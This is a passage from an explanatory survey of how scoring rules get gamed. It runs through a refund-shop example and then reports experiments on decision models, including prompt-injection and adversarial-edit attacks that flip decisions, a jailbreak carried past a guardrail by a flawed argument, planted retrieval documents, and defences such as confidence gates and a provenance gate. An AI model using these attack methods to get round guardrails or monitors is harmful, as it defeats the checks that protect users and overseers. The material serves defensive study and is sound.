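If customers change their claims in response to the rule, the shop can try to choose a rule that anticipates them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier. Another, called Contestant, sees it and may change the input at a cost:

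Contestant's best move from *x* = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Here *f*(*y*) is the classifier's decision, +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of moving from *x* to *y*. Contestant gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected, so Contestant moves only if moving costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people by their original features. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home. That number is a good predictor of success until parents fill an attic with unread books.

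Suppose the shop scores claims and wants to pay those that would score at least 80 without rewriting. A refund is worth 40 to the customer, and each extra point takes effort worth 2. If the shop sets the bar at 80, everyone who starts above 60 will get paid, rewriting if they need to. If it sets the bar at 100, only people who start above 80 find the effort worthwhile, and the shop pays the right claims again. But a customer with a valid claim that starts at 81 now puts in effort worth 38 to collect 40, and an honest customer who doesn't know about the bar gets nothing.

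Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule under a broad class of costs, including the price of extra books. They also prove that no efficient method exists for costs in general, under a standard assumption in computer science (P ≠ NP). On spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when they had the costs partly wrong and simulated only a little gaming. They reject secrecy as a robust alternative because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

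All of this depends on rewriting being expensive. If a chatbot cuts the cost from 2 to 0.02 per point, a customer can gain up to 2,000 points for less than the refund is worth, and no reasonable threshold excludes anyone. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) examines this change by comparing the best responses of the older theory with those a language model generates, in settings such as loans, hiring and law school admissions.

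Two studies of Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work, suggest how much it matters when applications become easy to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the site gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters, letters became more closely tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimated a model of the same market and simulated hiring with written applications that revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Human employers read the letters on the site and, unlike a fixed program, noticed that they had lost their meaning.

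### Gaming and improvement

Some responses to a rule are what its designer wants. If the shop ranks its packers by how few breakages customers report, a packer can raise their rank by using more padding, or, without protecting the goods any better, by putting a note in the box asking customers not to complain.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the distinction precise. A rule encourages improvement if the true outcome gets better, on average, once people have responded:

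improvement = E[outcome after people adapt] − E[outcome before]

A scoring rule encourages gaming if the outcome it is meant to predict does not improve, on average, when people respond to the rule. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, applicants will pad their records and learn nothing. The same historical data can fit either explanation. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

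A rule doesn't have to use only causes. In one example, the easiest way for people to raise a symptom involves improving the underlying cause, so a rule based on the symptom still works. *Gaming Helps!* (2020) uses people's attempts to raise their scores as a kind of experiment. If a feature goes up and the outcome doesn't, the feature was not a cause.

The refund shop can expect less benefit when customers write to suit the score, because the parcel has already arrived broken or intact by then. Under Miller and colleagues' definition, every change to the message is therefore gaming, even when an honest customer adds a missing order number. That seems too harsh, because the order number makes the score more accurate without changing whether the claim is valid. A shop that treats all rewriting as suspect will lose useful information.

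### Retraining on data the model has changed

Most companies would retrain the model on recent claims when claims change. Customers then respond to the new model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges more interest and so makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

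Let *D*(*θ*) be the data that result when model *θ* is in use. Retraining picks the model with the smallest average loss on the data that the current model produced:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average loss on *D*(*θ*ₜ)

A model is *stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

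where *ε* measures how far the data move when the model changes a little, *β* how strongly the training process reacts to a change in the data, and *γ* how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. In words, people's reaction to the model must be weak compared with the pull of the data towards one answer. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

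Suppose that before anyone knew about the model, detailed messages were valid 30 percentage points more often than short ones. The shop's model gives detailed messages a credit of 30 points, which attracts cheats who add details. Each point of credit lowers the true advantage by *ε* points, and each retraining sets the credit to the advantage in the latest claims:

new credit = 30 − *ε* × old credit

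With squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are equal here, so the condition is *ε* < 1.

| | Credit if *ε* = 0.5 | Credit if *ε* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 30 |
| After 1 retraining | 15 | −6 |
| After 2 | 22.5 | 37.2 |
| After 3 | 18.8 | −14.6 |
| After 4 | 20.6 | 47.6 |

When cheats react moderately, the credit settles at 20. When they react strongly, every retraining overshoots, and the shop alternates between favouring detail and punishing it. Real swings would eventually stop growing, but they might not die out. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining jumps between 0 and 1 forever.

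Even a stable model may not be the best one. In another of their examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. With a basic bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable model has a setting of 0.25, but the model with the smallest average loss has a setting of about 0.33. Its loss is smaller partly because its predictions make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A small loss also doesn't mean that anyone is better off. For example, a bank's model may predict defaults accurately because the bank's interest rates cause them.

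Researchers have since relaxed the conditions and applied the theory to language models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist when predictions have strong effects, but shows that a mixture of models can be stable. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that even when a model has a large influence, retraining tends to find factors in the outcomes that don't depend on the model, and applies this to language models that learn from data they helped to create. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) covers systems that keep updating themselves and so change their own future training data. Uncertainty from one round carries into the next. The refund shop has a more basic problem. It doesn't know *ε*, and can learn it only by changing the model and watching what customers do.

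### Outcomes that past decisions have shaped

The retraining example assumed that the shop learns which claims were valid. In practice it may find out only for the claims it pays, because customers who get a refund send the goods back for inspection. Statisticians call outcomes recorded in this way *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court.

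Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly retraining can then go wrong. In their simplest example, every applicant would have a good outcome, but the model accepts only one type, which makes up a tenth of applicants. The best model of the kind they consider would treat all types the same if it were trained on everyone's outcomes. Retraining on only the accepted applicants' outcomes instead pushes the model to the strongest preference it can express. This happens even though no applicant reacts to the model, because the decision maker never sees its mistakes about the people it rejects.

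Their remedy assigns each rejected case a range of possible probabilities and trains against the worst case in that range. They prove that the resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the model that full information would produce, and in a lending simulation the two performed almost equally well. The strength of this guarantee depends on how accurate and narrow the ranges are. A shop that knows nothing about its refused claims has to use a range from 0 to 1, which always contains the true probability but makes the guarantee weak.

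A decision can also change an outcome that the shop does record. Suppose 30% of a certain group of accounts would commit fraud if left alone, but a phone call from a clerk cuts this to 5%, and clerks call 80% of them. The recorded rate is:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

A model trained on these records correctly predicts a fraud rate of 10%. If the shop concludes that the accounts are safe and stops calling, fraud rises to 30%. The shop needed the expected outcome without a call, written E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *X* is what it knows about the account. The model estimated E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under the shop's past mixture of calls and no calls.

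*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models notice this difference when asked to write code for a predictive model. The settings were child-welfare screening, extra care for patients, and job training. The code had to predict what would happen without the intervention, and one accepted solution was to train only on people who had not received it. Six models answered in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, giving 9,240 responses across seven versions of the prompt.

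| Correct code without a hint | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0 of 169 | 34 of 150 |
| Healthcare | 0 of 180 | 3 of 150 |
| Employment | 36 of 180 | 117 of 150 |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results are better because researchers have written so much about that dataset. When the prompt explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. So they could solve the problem but often didn't unless prompted. Of their 150 child-welfare responses without a hint, 86 described the problem in the explanation but left it in the code, though 63 of those included a warning.

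A language model scored the responses, and nobody ran the code. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the scores for the newer models' code in 104 of 105 cases. Which code counts as correct also depends on assumptions about the data. Training on accounts that clerks didn't call works only if the shop's records include every factor that both influenced which accounts the clerks called and predicts fraud, and if the clerks left some accounts of every kind uncalled. When told to use this method, the newer models mentioned at least one such assumption in 95 of 450 responses.

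These omissions matter more if people defer to the model. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. An analyst who accepts the wrong target can test the resulting model carefully and still find it accurate, because the test uses the same records.

### When a proxy stays useful under pressure

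Goodhart's law is a tendency, and the theory identifies conditions under which a proxy remains useful, one of which is moderate pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that in its setting, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes disaster unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". This shows that such proxies exist, but not how much pressure is safe. In the table of rare errors above, the safe minimum was closer to 2 than to 4, but finding that required knowing the true strengths.

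A fading correlation is not a reliable sign that a score has stopped working either. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a *benign* form of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls to zero while the goal keeps improving. This happens with normal distributions when the goal varies more than the error. The shop would need to check the validity of the claims it selects, since the correlation could lead it to abandon a score that still works.

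A proxy also lasts longer if it is hard to raise without raising the thing it stands for. A customer can rewrite a message in seconds, but would need the courier's help to change a delivery record. Employers on Freelancer.com switched to a measure that was harder to fake when they turned from cover letters to work histories. Such a switch delays gaming more than it prevents it, because people then try to game the new measure. For example, if the shop starts paying whenever the courier has no signature, some customers will stop signing.

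Finally, the shop needs to see some outcomes that its own decisions did not select. It could inspect a small random sample of claims from every range of scores, including those it would normally refuse, and skip calls to a few risky accounts. Each of these cases may cost more than following the model. If a wrong payout costs 100 and the shop pays 50 claims it would otherwise refuse, the experiment costs at most 5,000 and provides evidence about refused claims that retraining on paid claims could not supply.

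## Experiments on models that return decisions

Since September 2026, researchers have measured how often real decision models get cases wrong and how hard it is to push a score over a threshold, neither of which this theory quantifies. They worked mostly with Jev, which is cheap to query. Nearly every answer in their experiments had a valid format, but many were wrong.

### Names that override definitions

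In a Choice question, each option has a short name, such as "yes", and a definition of what it means for the task, such as "A human should inspect this run." The two normally agree, so a model's accuracy doesn't show which one it follows. To test this, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, asked each question once with the normal pairing and once with the definitions exchanged, so that "yes" meant that nobody needed to look at the run. The input stated the new pairing. A model that follows the definitions should pick the same definition both times, so it should return the opposite name after the exchange.

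The test used 1,200 binary questions about invoices, AI agent logs, security alerts and customer-service conversations. The *flip rate* here is the share of questions on which the model picked a different definition after the swap. As a control, Sun and colleagues made the same swap with meaningless names, such as 0 and 1. They tested Jev and also Laya, a decision model with open weights.

| Option names | Flip rate on Jev | Flip rate on Laya |
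|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 32.5% | 76.9% |
| false / true | 31.9% | 49.7% |
| negative / positive | 4.2% | 48.3% |
| 0 / 1 | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| A / B | 1.7% | 6.0% |

Jev sometimes answers identical requests differently, but that explains little of this. When Sun and colleagues sent 300 unchanged questions twice, at most 1.33% of the decisions differed. Names made of random letters and digits gave results similar to those for 0 and 1.

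With yes/no names, Laya ranked the cases backwards, which no choice of threshold can repair. Its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, fell from 93.8% to 23.2%. Random scores would achieve 50%. Jev's AUC fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, not much better than random.

A type check cannot catch these errors. A typed model computes one score for each option on the developer's list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so it cannot return an answer outside the list, whatever it has learned. "Yes" is an allowed answer both before and after the swap. The type-error rate was therefore 0% in every condition, including the one in which Laya's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two classes) was 28.4%.

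Few developers would define "yes" as "no", so 32.5% is not an estimate of how often Jev errs in ordinary use. A partial mismatch is a more likely danger, such as a difference between the refund shop's definition of "valid" and the one the model applies. Sun and colleagues did not measure such mismatches.

They suggest using neutral names and putting the meaning into the definitions, or training models with randomised names, but they tested neither as a remedy. Neutral names did not lower Jev's accuracy on the binary questions. But on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. A developer should test neutral names on labelled cases before relying on them.

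### Calibration on ordinary inputs

A confidence gate depends on the model's scores as well as its answers. In Islam's test on banking messages, Jev's scores were far from calibrated in the middle of their range. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, 2026) got more favourable results from a much larger test, in which they sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for less than $10. They found its probabilities on Choice questions well calibrated, and its accuracy reached 95% to 99% on several datasets, including film reviews and school science questions.

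Jev's yes/no probabilities ranked cases well but worked badly with a threshold of 0.5. On 116 examples of possible prompt injection, Jev raised no false alarms at that threshold but missed half the attacks. On unfair contract terms, using 1,000 labelled examples to choose thresholds raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.75.

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

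calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |share right in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|

where *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b* and *n* is the total. Mixing different kinds of cases can make this figure look better than it is, because scores that are too high on one task cancel scores that are too low on another. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which used Jev to detect misbehaviour by other AI systems, reports an error of 0.047 over all its benchmarks together. Within single benchmarks the median was 0.168, when a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.074 through chance alone. On 24 of 31 benchmarks, the error was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

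The main fault was a wrong base rate. Jev's average probability missed the true share of positive cases by a median of 12.5 percentage points, although Jev still ranked the cases well. Elkan's formula corrects for a known change in the base rate, but an attempt to infer the right base rate from Jev's scores alone made its decisions worse. Fitting a threshold on only ten labelled cases helped more, raising the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793. The refund shop handles one kind of case, so the single-benchmark figures are a better guide for it than the pooled figure.

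Errors can also be concentrated in one part of the confidence range. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a group of Laya's answers with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which 72.2% were right. If the shop paid claims like these automatically, each would cost it 27.8 on average, compared with 5 for using a clerk. The result applies to one released version of Laya on one set of questions. Standard methods for correcting the scores run in milliseconds, but somebody has to label the cases first.

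Even with labels, developers can easily set the threshold too low. The obvious method is to try many thresholds on a labelled sample and keep the lowest one at which, say, 95% of the accepted answers are right. This favours thresholds that did well on that sample by chance, a small case of regressional Goodhart. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tested such thresholds on Laya and Jev, and they missed the target accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a method that accepts a threshold only on strong statistical evidence, met the target in all 190.

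That guarantee holds only for cases like those in the sample. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on English text to guarantee 95% accuracy, but it achieved that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other locales. Guarantees they set on clean text also failed on text with ordinary typing errors. Even Learn then Test sometimes failed on newly collected items.

### Edits that flip correct decisions

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how deliberate edits to the input affect Jev's answers. They assembled 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as sorting support requests and moderating posts, and attacked them with twelve kinds of edit. For most kinds, a language model wrote candidate edits and improved them based on how they changed Jev's probabilities, until the answer changed or the budget ran out. Nine kinds altered only the material being evaluated, which is the part an outsider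 most often writes, and the other three altered the answer options.

A changed decision is an error only if the edit leaves the right answer the same. If someone adds to a refund claim that the parcel arrived intact, for example, the decision should change. Hu and colleagues therefore had language models review the edits, and kept 5,586 of 7,802. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, sent each edited version three times, and counted an attack as successful when at least two of the three answers were wrong.

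The attacks flipped Jev's correct decision in 46.3% of question-and-method pairs, with each question counted in up to twelve pairs. At least one method succeeded on 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly. When Hu and colleagues sent the unchanged questions again, 4 of 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong.

| Kind of edit | Correct decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| Put the options in another order | 2.4% |
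| Paraphrase a sentence | 8.0% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 9.1% |
| Change characters within words | 24.1% |
| Add a third party's opinion | 57.5% |
| Add irrelevant background | 67.4% |
| Add a flawed argument | 77.2% |
| Pose as an administrator | 86.1% |
| Order the model to give another answer | 92.0% |

The result for flawed arguments is the most troublesome for defenders, because many defences against prompt injection work by detecting instructions in data, and these arguments contain none. A keyword filter for commands matched only 17 of the 536 arguments.

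On a sample of 465 pairs, the first edit the language model proposed flipped 13.1% of decisions, and the full search flipped 43.2%. Successful arguments and commands took a median of 24 queries, which normally cost well under a cent in total on Jev. An attacker may not need access to the target, because the edits that Hu and colleagues had developed on Jev flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of correct decisions on eight open models without further search.

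The exact figures are uncertain because the reference answer for 586 of the 862 questions is Jev's own stable answer over ten runs, and people reviewed or settled only 185. If a stable answer was wrong, an edit that corrected it would count as a successful attack. Such cases are probably rare, since three language models that answered blind agreed with 584 of the 591 labels that originally came from Jev, though language models can share mistakes. Jev's 92.9% accuracy before the attacks is also nearly meaningless as a measure of quality, because most of the reference answers are its own.

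The review of the edits is a weaker part of the study. Hu and colleagues compared the review with another language model's labels on 52 edits from successful attacks. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for the first stage of the review and 0.41 for a stricter stage. If every edit that the review removed counts as a failed attack, the flip rate falls to 32.3%, which is still far above the rate for unchanged questions.

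### What a confidence gate stops

Hu and colleagues then added a confidence gate after Jev, with a threshold of 0.8. They used only questions that Jev had answered correctly and with confidence above the threshold before the attack, and left out yes/no questions, for which Jev returns no separate confidence. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers passed the gate, and none of those was wrong. Under attack, 58.7% passed, and 23.5% of those were wrong. So out of 1,000 attacked requests, the software would carry out about 587 decisions, 138 of them wrong, and send the other 413 to a person.

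The 23.5% figure covers only attacked inputs, so it is not the error rate of a service in normal use. If one refund claim in a hundred carried such an edit, the edits would cause about 14 wrong actions per 10,000 claims. But the figure averages over twelve methods, most of which a competent attacker would not choose. Among requests that ordered the model to give another answer, 42.1% passed the gate and 98.1% of those were wrong, so about 41% of these attacks led to a wrong action.

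A stricter gate of 0.99 reduced the share of executed decisions that were wrong to 7.9%, but only 37.7% of requests remained automatic. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can send edits that lower Jev's confidence and fill the reviewers' queue.

Hu and colleagues also tried one attack on their own installation of a real product, Agentgateway, an open-source program that screens messages on their way to a language model. Its Jev guardrail rejects any message that scores 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 3. A well-known *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model drop its rules, scored 2.5, and the guardrail stopped it every time. When the researchers inserted a flawed argument, the message scored below 1.9 in all three trials and got through. They had picked this edit after screening several, so the result shows that the guardrail can fail, but not how often.

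### Why measured injection rates differ

Direct commands flip 92.0% of Jev's decisions, but Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, found that prompt injection steered Jev to the attacker's choice in only 9 of 510 cases (1.8%). The cases came from InjecAgent, a public test set in which an agent reads a tool's result that contains a planted instruction. Jev had to choose whether to finish the user's task, call the same tool again, or call the tool the attacker wanted. When the researchers added a prefix telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, which strengthens the attack on some chatbots, Jev never chose the attacker's tool.

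Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, found rates in between. They added text from four fixed injection templates to the material Jev was judging, on tasks ranging from spam filtering to choosing a function to call. At least one template flipped the answer in 46.3% of the cases Jev had answered correctly. The match with Hu and colleagues' overall rate is a coincidence.

| | Hu and colleagues, direct commands | Lan and colleagues | Wu and Lim |
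|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per case | Up to 96, written by a language model | 4 fixed templates | 1 fixed text, then 24 variations |
| Attacker's aim | Another answer to the same question | Another answer to the same question | A tool that serves the attacker's goal |
| What counts | Wrong in at least 2 of 3 calls | Any template gives a wrong answer | Jev picks the attacker's tool |
| Success rate | 92.0% | 46.3% | 1.8%, then 3.5% |

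The search budget explains much of the difference between the first two columns. With a single attempt, the two experiments roughly agree. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, injected commands worked only about a quarter of the time on the first proposal, and in Lan and colleagues' experiment, each template alone flipped between 15% and 32% of decisions.

Wu and Lim's success rate stays low even with more attempts, partly because of their search method. It was limited to 72 fixed combinations of wording, while Hu and colleagues used a language model that could write new text for each question. The 24 extra queries raised the average of the highest probability found for the attacker's tool from 0.043 to 0.084, but raised the number of successes only from 9 to 18. Here, Wu and Lim counted an attack as a success if Jev picked the tool in at least three of five fresh calls.

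The cases themselves were also harder to attack. Wu and Lim calculated a *decision margin* for each one, the probability of the safe action minus that of the attacker's tool before the search began. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases with a margin of 0.1 or less. With wider margins, it succeeded in 1 of 468 cases where the planted text sat inside a longer tool result, and in 4 of 29 where the attacker had written most of the result. This analysis is exploratory, and all 13 narrow-margin cases involved the same goal, a call to emergency services.

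Requiring the attacker's specific answer instead of any wrong one lowers Lan and colleagues' success rate only from 46.3% to 41.9%. Under that stricter criterion, Hu and colleagues' commands succeeded 92.2% of the time on Choice questions. Counting a case as lost if any of four templates works has a larger effect, since the best single template flipped 31.6% of cases.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the task, in ways that are hard to predict. When Lan and colleagues also allowed injection into the question itself, the attacks flipped 96.7% of Jev's correct decisions about which function to call, so choosing between tools is not inherently safe. On film reviews, the attacks flipped 2.0% of correct decisions when Jev had to pick an option and 57.1% when it answered yes/no questions. Running Hu and colleagues' search on Wu and Lim's cases would separate the effect of the search from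 that of the cases, but neither paper does this.

The high figure is more relevant to the refund shop because the customer writes most of the input, wants the other answer to the same question, and can practice on Jev's public interface. An agent that reads a long web page containing one planted sentence is closer to Wu and Lim's conditions.

Other decision models are also vulnerable. Lan and colleagues ran 374 selected injections on 30 models, and the accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions fell from 85.3% to 57.2%. Jev's fell from 98.1% to 8.3%, but that comparison is unfair to Jev because they had selected injections that worked on Jev and five other models. They also confirmed that flip rates can exaggerate a model's vulnerability when nobody checks the edits. When they reworded inputs without injecting anything, at least one edit flipped Jev's answer in 69.7% of cases. The rate fell to 36.6%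 when they counted only edits after which two other language models still found the right answer.

### Comments that add no facts

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, asked whether an attacker could still influence a model's decision if a company removed commands from its inputs and verified any facts that outsiders supplied. In their setting, a case has a record, such as a support ticket, followed by comments that the application labels as external. The attacker can write up to ten short comments but cannot change the record, the question or the labels. The comments may not state a new fact about the case, contradict the record, alter the question, name the answer to give or claim authority.

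The restriction makes errors easy to identify. Wang and colleagues treat the right answer as a function of a rule, which the question fixes, and the facts of the case:

right answer = *R*(*F*)

If the comments change neither *R* nor *F*, the right answer stays the same, so any flip of a correct decision is an error and nobody has to judge the new answer on its merits.

The attack, called LEVER, uses one language model to write comments and a second to check them. Each comment takes one of four approaches: it reinterprets a fact in the record, adds a step of reasoning, proposes another reading of the question's criterion, or presents a wrong answer as better supported. The second model isn't given the right answer and discards every comment that breaks a rule. The search then extends the comments that moved Jev's probabilities the most.

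Wang and colleagues tested 300 items from three public benchmarks and attacked the 216 that the model Jev initially answered correctly. They counted a flip only if the answer moved past the decision boundary by a set margin, to exclude small fluctuations. The LEVER attack flipped 75 of the 216 decisions (34.7%), and successful attacks took about 14 queries on average. In five other models, between 47% and 67% of the correct decisions flipped under attack.

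A third language model, not used in the search, rechecked the 75 successful comments and passed 65, which lowers the success rate to 30.1%. An earlier attack called JevOut flipped 56.6% of decisions, but 99 of its 125 successes added new facts, and only 10.9% of its attacks passed the same check. Two graduate students examined 30 of LEVER's successes without knowing which method had produced them. The students never agreed that a comment added a new fact, and 27 of the 30 passed when one student's objection was enough to fail a comment. Of the 75 flips, 72 recurred in all five repeat queries.

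LEVER worked best on questions that call for a broad judgment. It flipped 65.7% of decisions about long stories, such as who had the motive and opportunity for a crime, but only 22.0% of decisions on yes/no questions about a short passage. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because a question rarely specifies how its criterion applies to every case, and a comment can exploit whatever is left unspecified. In the refund shop's question, for example, the word "valid" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

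LEVER flipped 15 of 58 decisions without arguing for another reading of the criterion, a tactic that could be seen as changing the question. It flipped 20 with that type of argument, and the difference was not statistically significant. A stronger writer would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest. On a subset of 59 items, replacing the 12-billion-parameter writer with a newer OpenAI model raised the rate of checked successes from 34% to 58%.

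### Deciding again without the outsiders

Wang and colleagues tested several defences against LEVER, first by replaying the 75 successful attacks and then by adapting the attack to each defence.

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked, of 75 | Fall in successes when the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to disregard the comments | 41 | 30% |
| Enclose the comments in markers | 43 | 30% |
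| Put a marker at every space in the comments | 37 | 24% |
| Repeat the task after the comments | 31 | 38% |
| Confidence gate | 48 | 38% |
| Drop comments that Jev says reinterpret the question | 49 | 62% |
| Provenance Gate | 75 | Not tested |

The confidence gate's figure was 48, but when there was no attack it also sent 56 of the 216 correct decisions to a person. The attacker can keep rewriting the comments until the attack gets past the other defences that read them.

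Their own defence, the *Provenance Gate*, relies on provenance, meaning information kept outside the model about where each piece of input came from. The application first queries the model with all the input, then again with only the record and the entries from authorised sources, such as a designated reviewer, leaving out the outsiders' comments. The gate returns the second decision. If the two differ, it holds the change and reports it. When no authorised entries have arrived, the application already has the second decision from before the comments came in, so the gate needs no extra query.

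The proof that outsiders cannot change the result is short:

decision returned = *M*(record + authorised entries, question)

The outsiders' comments do not appear on the right-hand side. If the model *M* always gives the same answer to the same input, and the application labels every source correctly, then no comment can affect the decision, even if the attacker knows exactly how the gate works. For this reason, Wang and colleagues didn't run an adaptive attack against it. The score of 75 out of 75 follows from the design and is mainly evidence that they built the gate correctly.

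An authorised source might also reinterpret the rule instead of reporting a fact. The second query therefore has the model rate how likely it is that any entry does this, and the gate sends the case to a person unless the model rates it as unlikely. In a small test with 18 authorised changes of fact, the gate let all of them through on Jev. On a much smaller model, it wrongly sent 45.5% of them to a person.

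The formula also shows the gate's drawbacks. The gate prevents all outsiders, honest or dishonest, from influencing the decision. If a customer comments that the courier photographed the wrong house, the decision doesn't change until an authorised reviewer enters that fact. The gate also doesn't improve the model, so it returns any error the model makes on the trusted material.

It cannot help at all when the attacker writes the main record, as in the refund shop, where the main record is the customer's message. Without the message, the shop has only the order and delivery records. The shop could decide from those records and use the message only to identify the complaint, but then it would no longer be using the model to judge whether the customer's story is true.

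### From a planted document to a harmful action

A model's answer can change without leading to a harmful action. In *Poisoned into Action*, Wu, Chang and Yan (2026) followed false information through every stage of two simulated workflows. In one, Jev decided whether to send a document in full, send a censored version or refuse. In the other, it decided whether to close a security incident, queue it for investigation or escalate it. Jev needed a reference document that explained a code in the case, and the attacker supplied a false explanation. Wu and colleagues ran 20 tasks three times each, for 60 trials per condition.

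They counted four events separately. *Exposure* means that the false text reached the model. A *wrong choice* is an incorrect answer. A *wrong execution* is an incorrect action that the software carried out. A *security violation* is a wrong execution that left the system in a state the security policy forbids. Escalating a harmless incident is a wrong execution but not a violation, because it wastes time without leaving anything unprotected.

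| Where the false explanation appeared | Exposed | Wrong execution | Security violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a planted document that the search retrieved | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| In a planted document with a companion document | 57 | 1 | 1 |
| In the description of the case | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| In the developer's own instructions | 60 | 60 | 30 |

Measuring only exposure would have made the first and third rows look equally bad, and measuring only wrong answers would have made the third look worse. The last row requires an attacker who can edit the developer's instructions, a much stronger position than being able to add a document to a library. A confidence gate would also have been least useful in that row, because half of its 60 wrong decisions had a confidence of at least 0.8, while the six errors caused by planted documents had confidences between 0.19 and 0.29.

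In a separate test, Wu and colleagues fixed which documents Jev received. Adding the correct reference reduced wrong executions from 119 of 120 to 55 of 120 when Jev also received a false reference, and from 60 of 120 to none when it also received a neutral document. The two reductions were nearly the same size, so the correct reference helped, but not specifically against the attack.

Wu and colleagues also tested a gate based on provenance. For each low-trust source among the retrieved documents, the gate removed all of that source's documents, repeated the search and asked Jev again. The software acted only if every new answer matched the original. They ran the gate on trials with both planted documents and on trials with none.

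| Trials and gate | Correct actions | Wrong actions | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no gate | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No attack, original gate | 44 | 0 | 16 |
| No attack, repaired gate | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Attack, no gate | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack, original gate | 49 | 0 | 11 |
| Attack, repaired gate | 49 | 0 | 11 |

Under attack, the gate kept the single wrong action from being executed, but it also blocked ten correct actions. Without an attack, it blocked sixteen correct actions and no wrong ones. Twelve of those sixteen were blocked because of a flaw in the rule. When no low-trust source was present, there was nothing to remove and therefore no second answer to compare, and the gate refused any action that lacked this comparison. Wu and colleagues added a check for such cases, which left four correct actions blocked.

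If a wrong action costs the refund shop 100 and each blocked action costs it 5 for a clerk to handle, the gate saves 45 per 60 attacked cases. On 60 ordinary cases, the original gate costs 80 and the repaired one 20. By this rough estimate, the original gate would pay for itself only if more than about 64% of all cases were under attack, and the repaired one only if more than about 31% were. These figures leave out the cost of the extra queries.

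These percentages depend on one prevented error, so another run could easily change them. Wu and colleagues did not test the gate on the planted document that caused five violations, where it might have prevented more. None of the three comparisons they specified in advance was statistically significant, and all 20 tasks came from two templates they had already used in development.

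## Experiments on models that grade and rank

In most of the experiments on Jev, the model had to decide what to do about a case. Model judges instead assess a piece of work, such as an answer, a translation or a resume. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function:

verdict = *P*(items, context)

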